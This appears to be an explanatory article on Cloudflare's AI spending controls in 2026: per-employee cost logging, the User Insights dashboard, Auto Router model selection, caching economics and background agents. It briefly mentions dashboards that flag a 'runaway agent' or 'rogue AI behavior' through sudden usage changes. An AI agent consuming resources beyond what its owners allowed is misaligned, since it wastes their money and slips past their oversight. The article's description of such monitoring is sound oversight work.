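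As with Agents Week, Cloudflare wanted to sell the solution to the problem it was describing. One of its examples is an imagined automatic job that "burned through 50 million tokens in a weekend". At the listed prices for Opus 5, those tokens would cost between $250 and $1,250, depending on how many were output tokens, so the example is less alarming than it sounds.

Cloudflare wrote that it was already tracking costs by employee and by team, but it didn't publish the results. It also wrote that every employee used AI tools daily. In April, only 60% of employees had used an AI coding tool even once in the period Cloudflare counted, so the new claim must either include other kinds of AI or be exaggerated.

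Tracking costs this way also lets employers watch their staff more closely. AI Gateway never received employees' email addresses in the system Thakur and colleagues described in April, but every log entry includes the employee's email address in the customer version that Cloudflare began testing in June.

In August the company added User Insights, a dashboard that shows each person's spending, favourite models and cache hit rate, according to Cloudflare's *Track AI spend and catch anomalous usage with User Insights* (2026). It also flags people whose use suddenly changes, which could mean a stolen account or a runaway agent. Cloudflare extends this to agents and offers the dashboard to all AI Gateway customers at no extra cost, according to *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*.

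### Choosing a model automatically

A large bill may mean that someone is wasting money, or only that their work is harder. On 30 September Cloudflare began sorting requests by type of task as well as by user and model, so that a company can see who uses an expensive model for easy jobs (Cloudflare's *Identify AI model overuse with User Insights* (2026)).

Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026), published the same day, describes a tool that chooses the model for the user. A small classifier, a program that sorts requests into categories, rates each request before it reaches a model. Auto Router then compares each model's expected quality with its price. The rating reflects how complex and ambiguous the request is, how much is at stake, and how much it depends on earlier context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026).

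In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router's success rate was ten percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much each failure costs. If Opus attempted 100 tasks at $3 each and completed 80, and Auto Router attempted them at $1 each and completed 70, Auto Router would save $200 but fail ten more tasks. That is a saving of $20 per extra failure, which would be lost if an engineer paid $100 an hour spent more than 12 minutes on each one.

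If automated tests catch Auto Router's 30 failed tasks, rerunning them on Opus would cost $90, for a total of $190 instead of $300. Routing is therefore safer for work that a program can check than for work where wrong answers are hard to spot.

InfoQ reports that practitioners doubted whether the classifier would keep track of the stakes through a long agent session. For example, an engineer might spend an hour with an agent planning to delete old customer records, then type "go ahead". That message looks trivial on its own but triggers the deletion.

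Switching models in the middle of a session can also cost more than it saves, because one model can't use text that another has cached. If a session has reached 100,000 tokens on Opus 5, the next request costs about 5 cents in cached input. Claude Haiku 4.5's list price is a fifth of Opus 5's, so a router that compared only list prices would switch to it, but Haiku would have to process the whole session from the start, which would cost at least 10 cents.

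### The reviewer's costs double, then fall

The AI code reviewer's cost per run doubled before Cloudflare's engineers used caching and routing to cut the bill by 68%. Cloudflare announced the reduction on 19 October in its post about "being obsessive about optimization". Its summary of the work gives no dollar amounts and no starting point for either change.

If the cost doubled from the spring average, it reached $2.38 per review. A 68% cut would then bring it to about $0.76, or 36% less than in spring. If the 68% refers to the total bill, the saving per review would be smaller if engineers also ran fewer reviews and larger if they ran more.

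A cut of that size is believable, given how much of the spring bill went on storing text. But a weaker model could lower the bill while missing serious bugs, so a cheaper review is an improvement only if it finds as many bugs as before. Cloudflare still hasn't published how many its reviewer misses.

### Agents that run without an engineer

Controlling costs will matter more if Cloudflare's agents start running without someone at a keyboard. In April Thakur and colleagues were planning background agents that run entirely in the cloud, with the same tools engineers have on their laptops. Such an agent could copy a repository, run its tests, fix what fails and open a merge request in one session. By May staff also had Cloudflare OS, the internal system for running agents that Prince was thinking of selling.

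An engineer can supervise only a few agents at once, which limits what each person spends. Background agents largely remove that limit, and every merge request they open triggers more AI reviews. AI Gateway's controls can also apply to background agents, because a company can give each agent its own identity and budget.

Background agents can also use computing power that would otherwise go unused. Chen and colleagues describe a queue in which Workers AI holds less urgent requests until its machines have spare capacity. In internal tests, these requests usually finished within five minutes. That wait would annoy an engineer in the middle of a task, but it makes little difference to an agent that scans code overnight.
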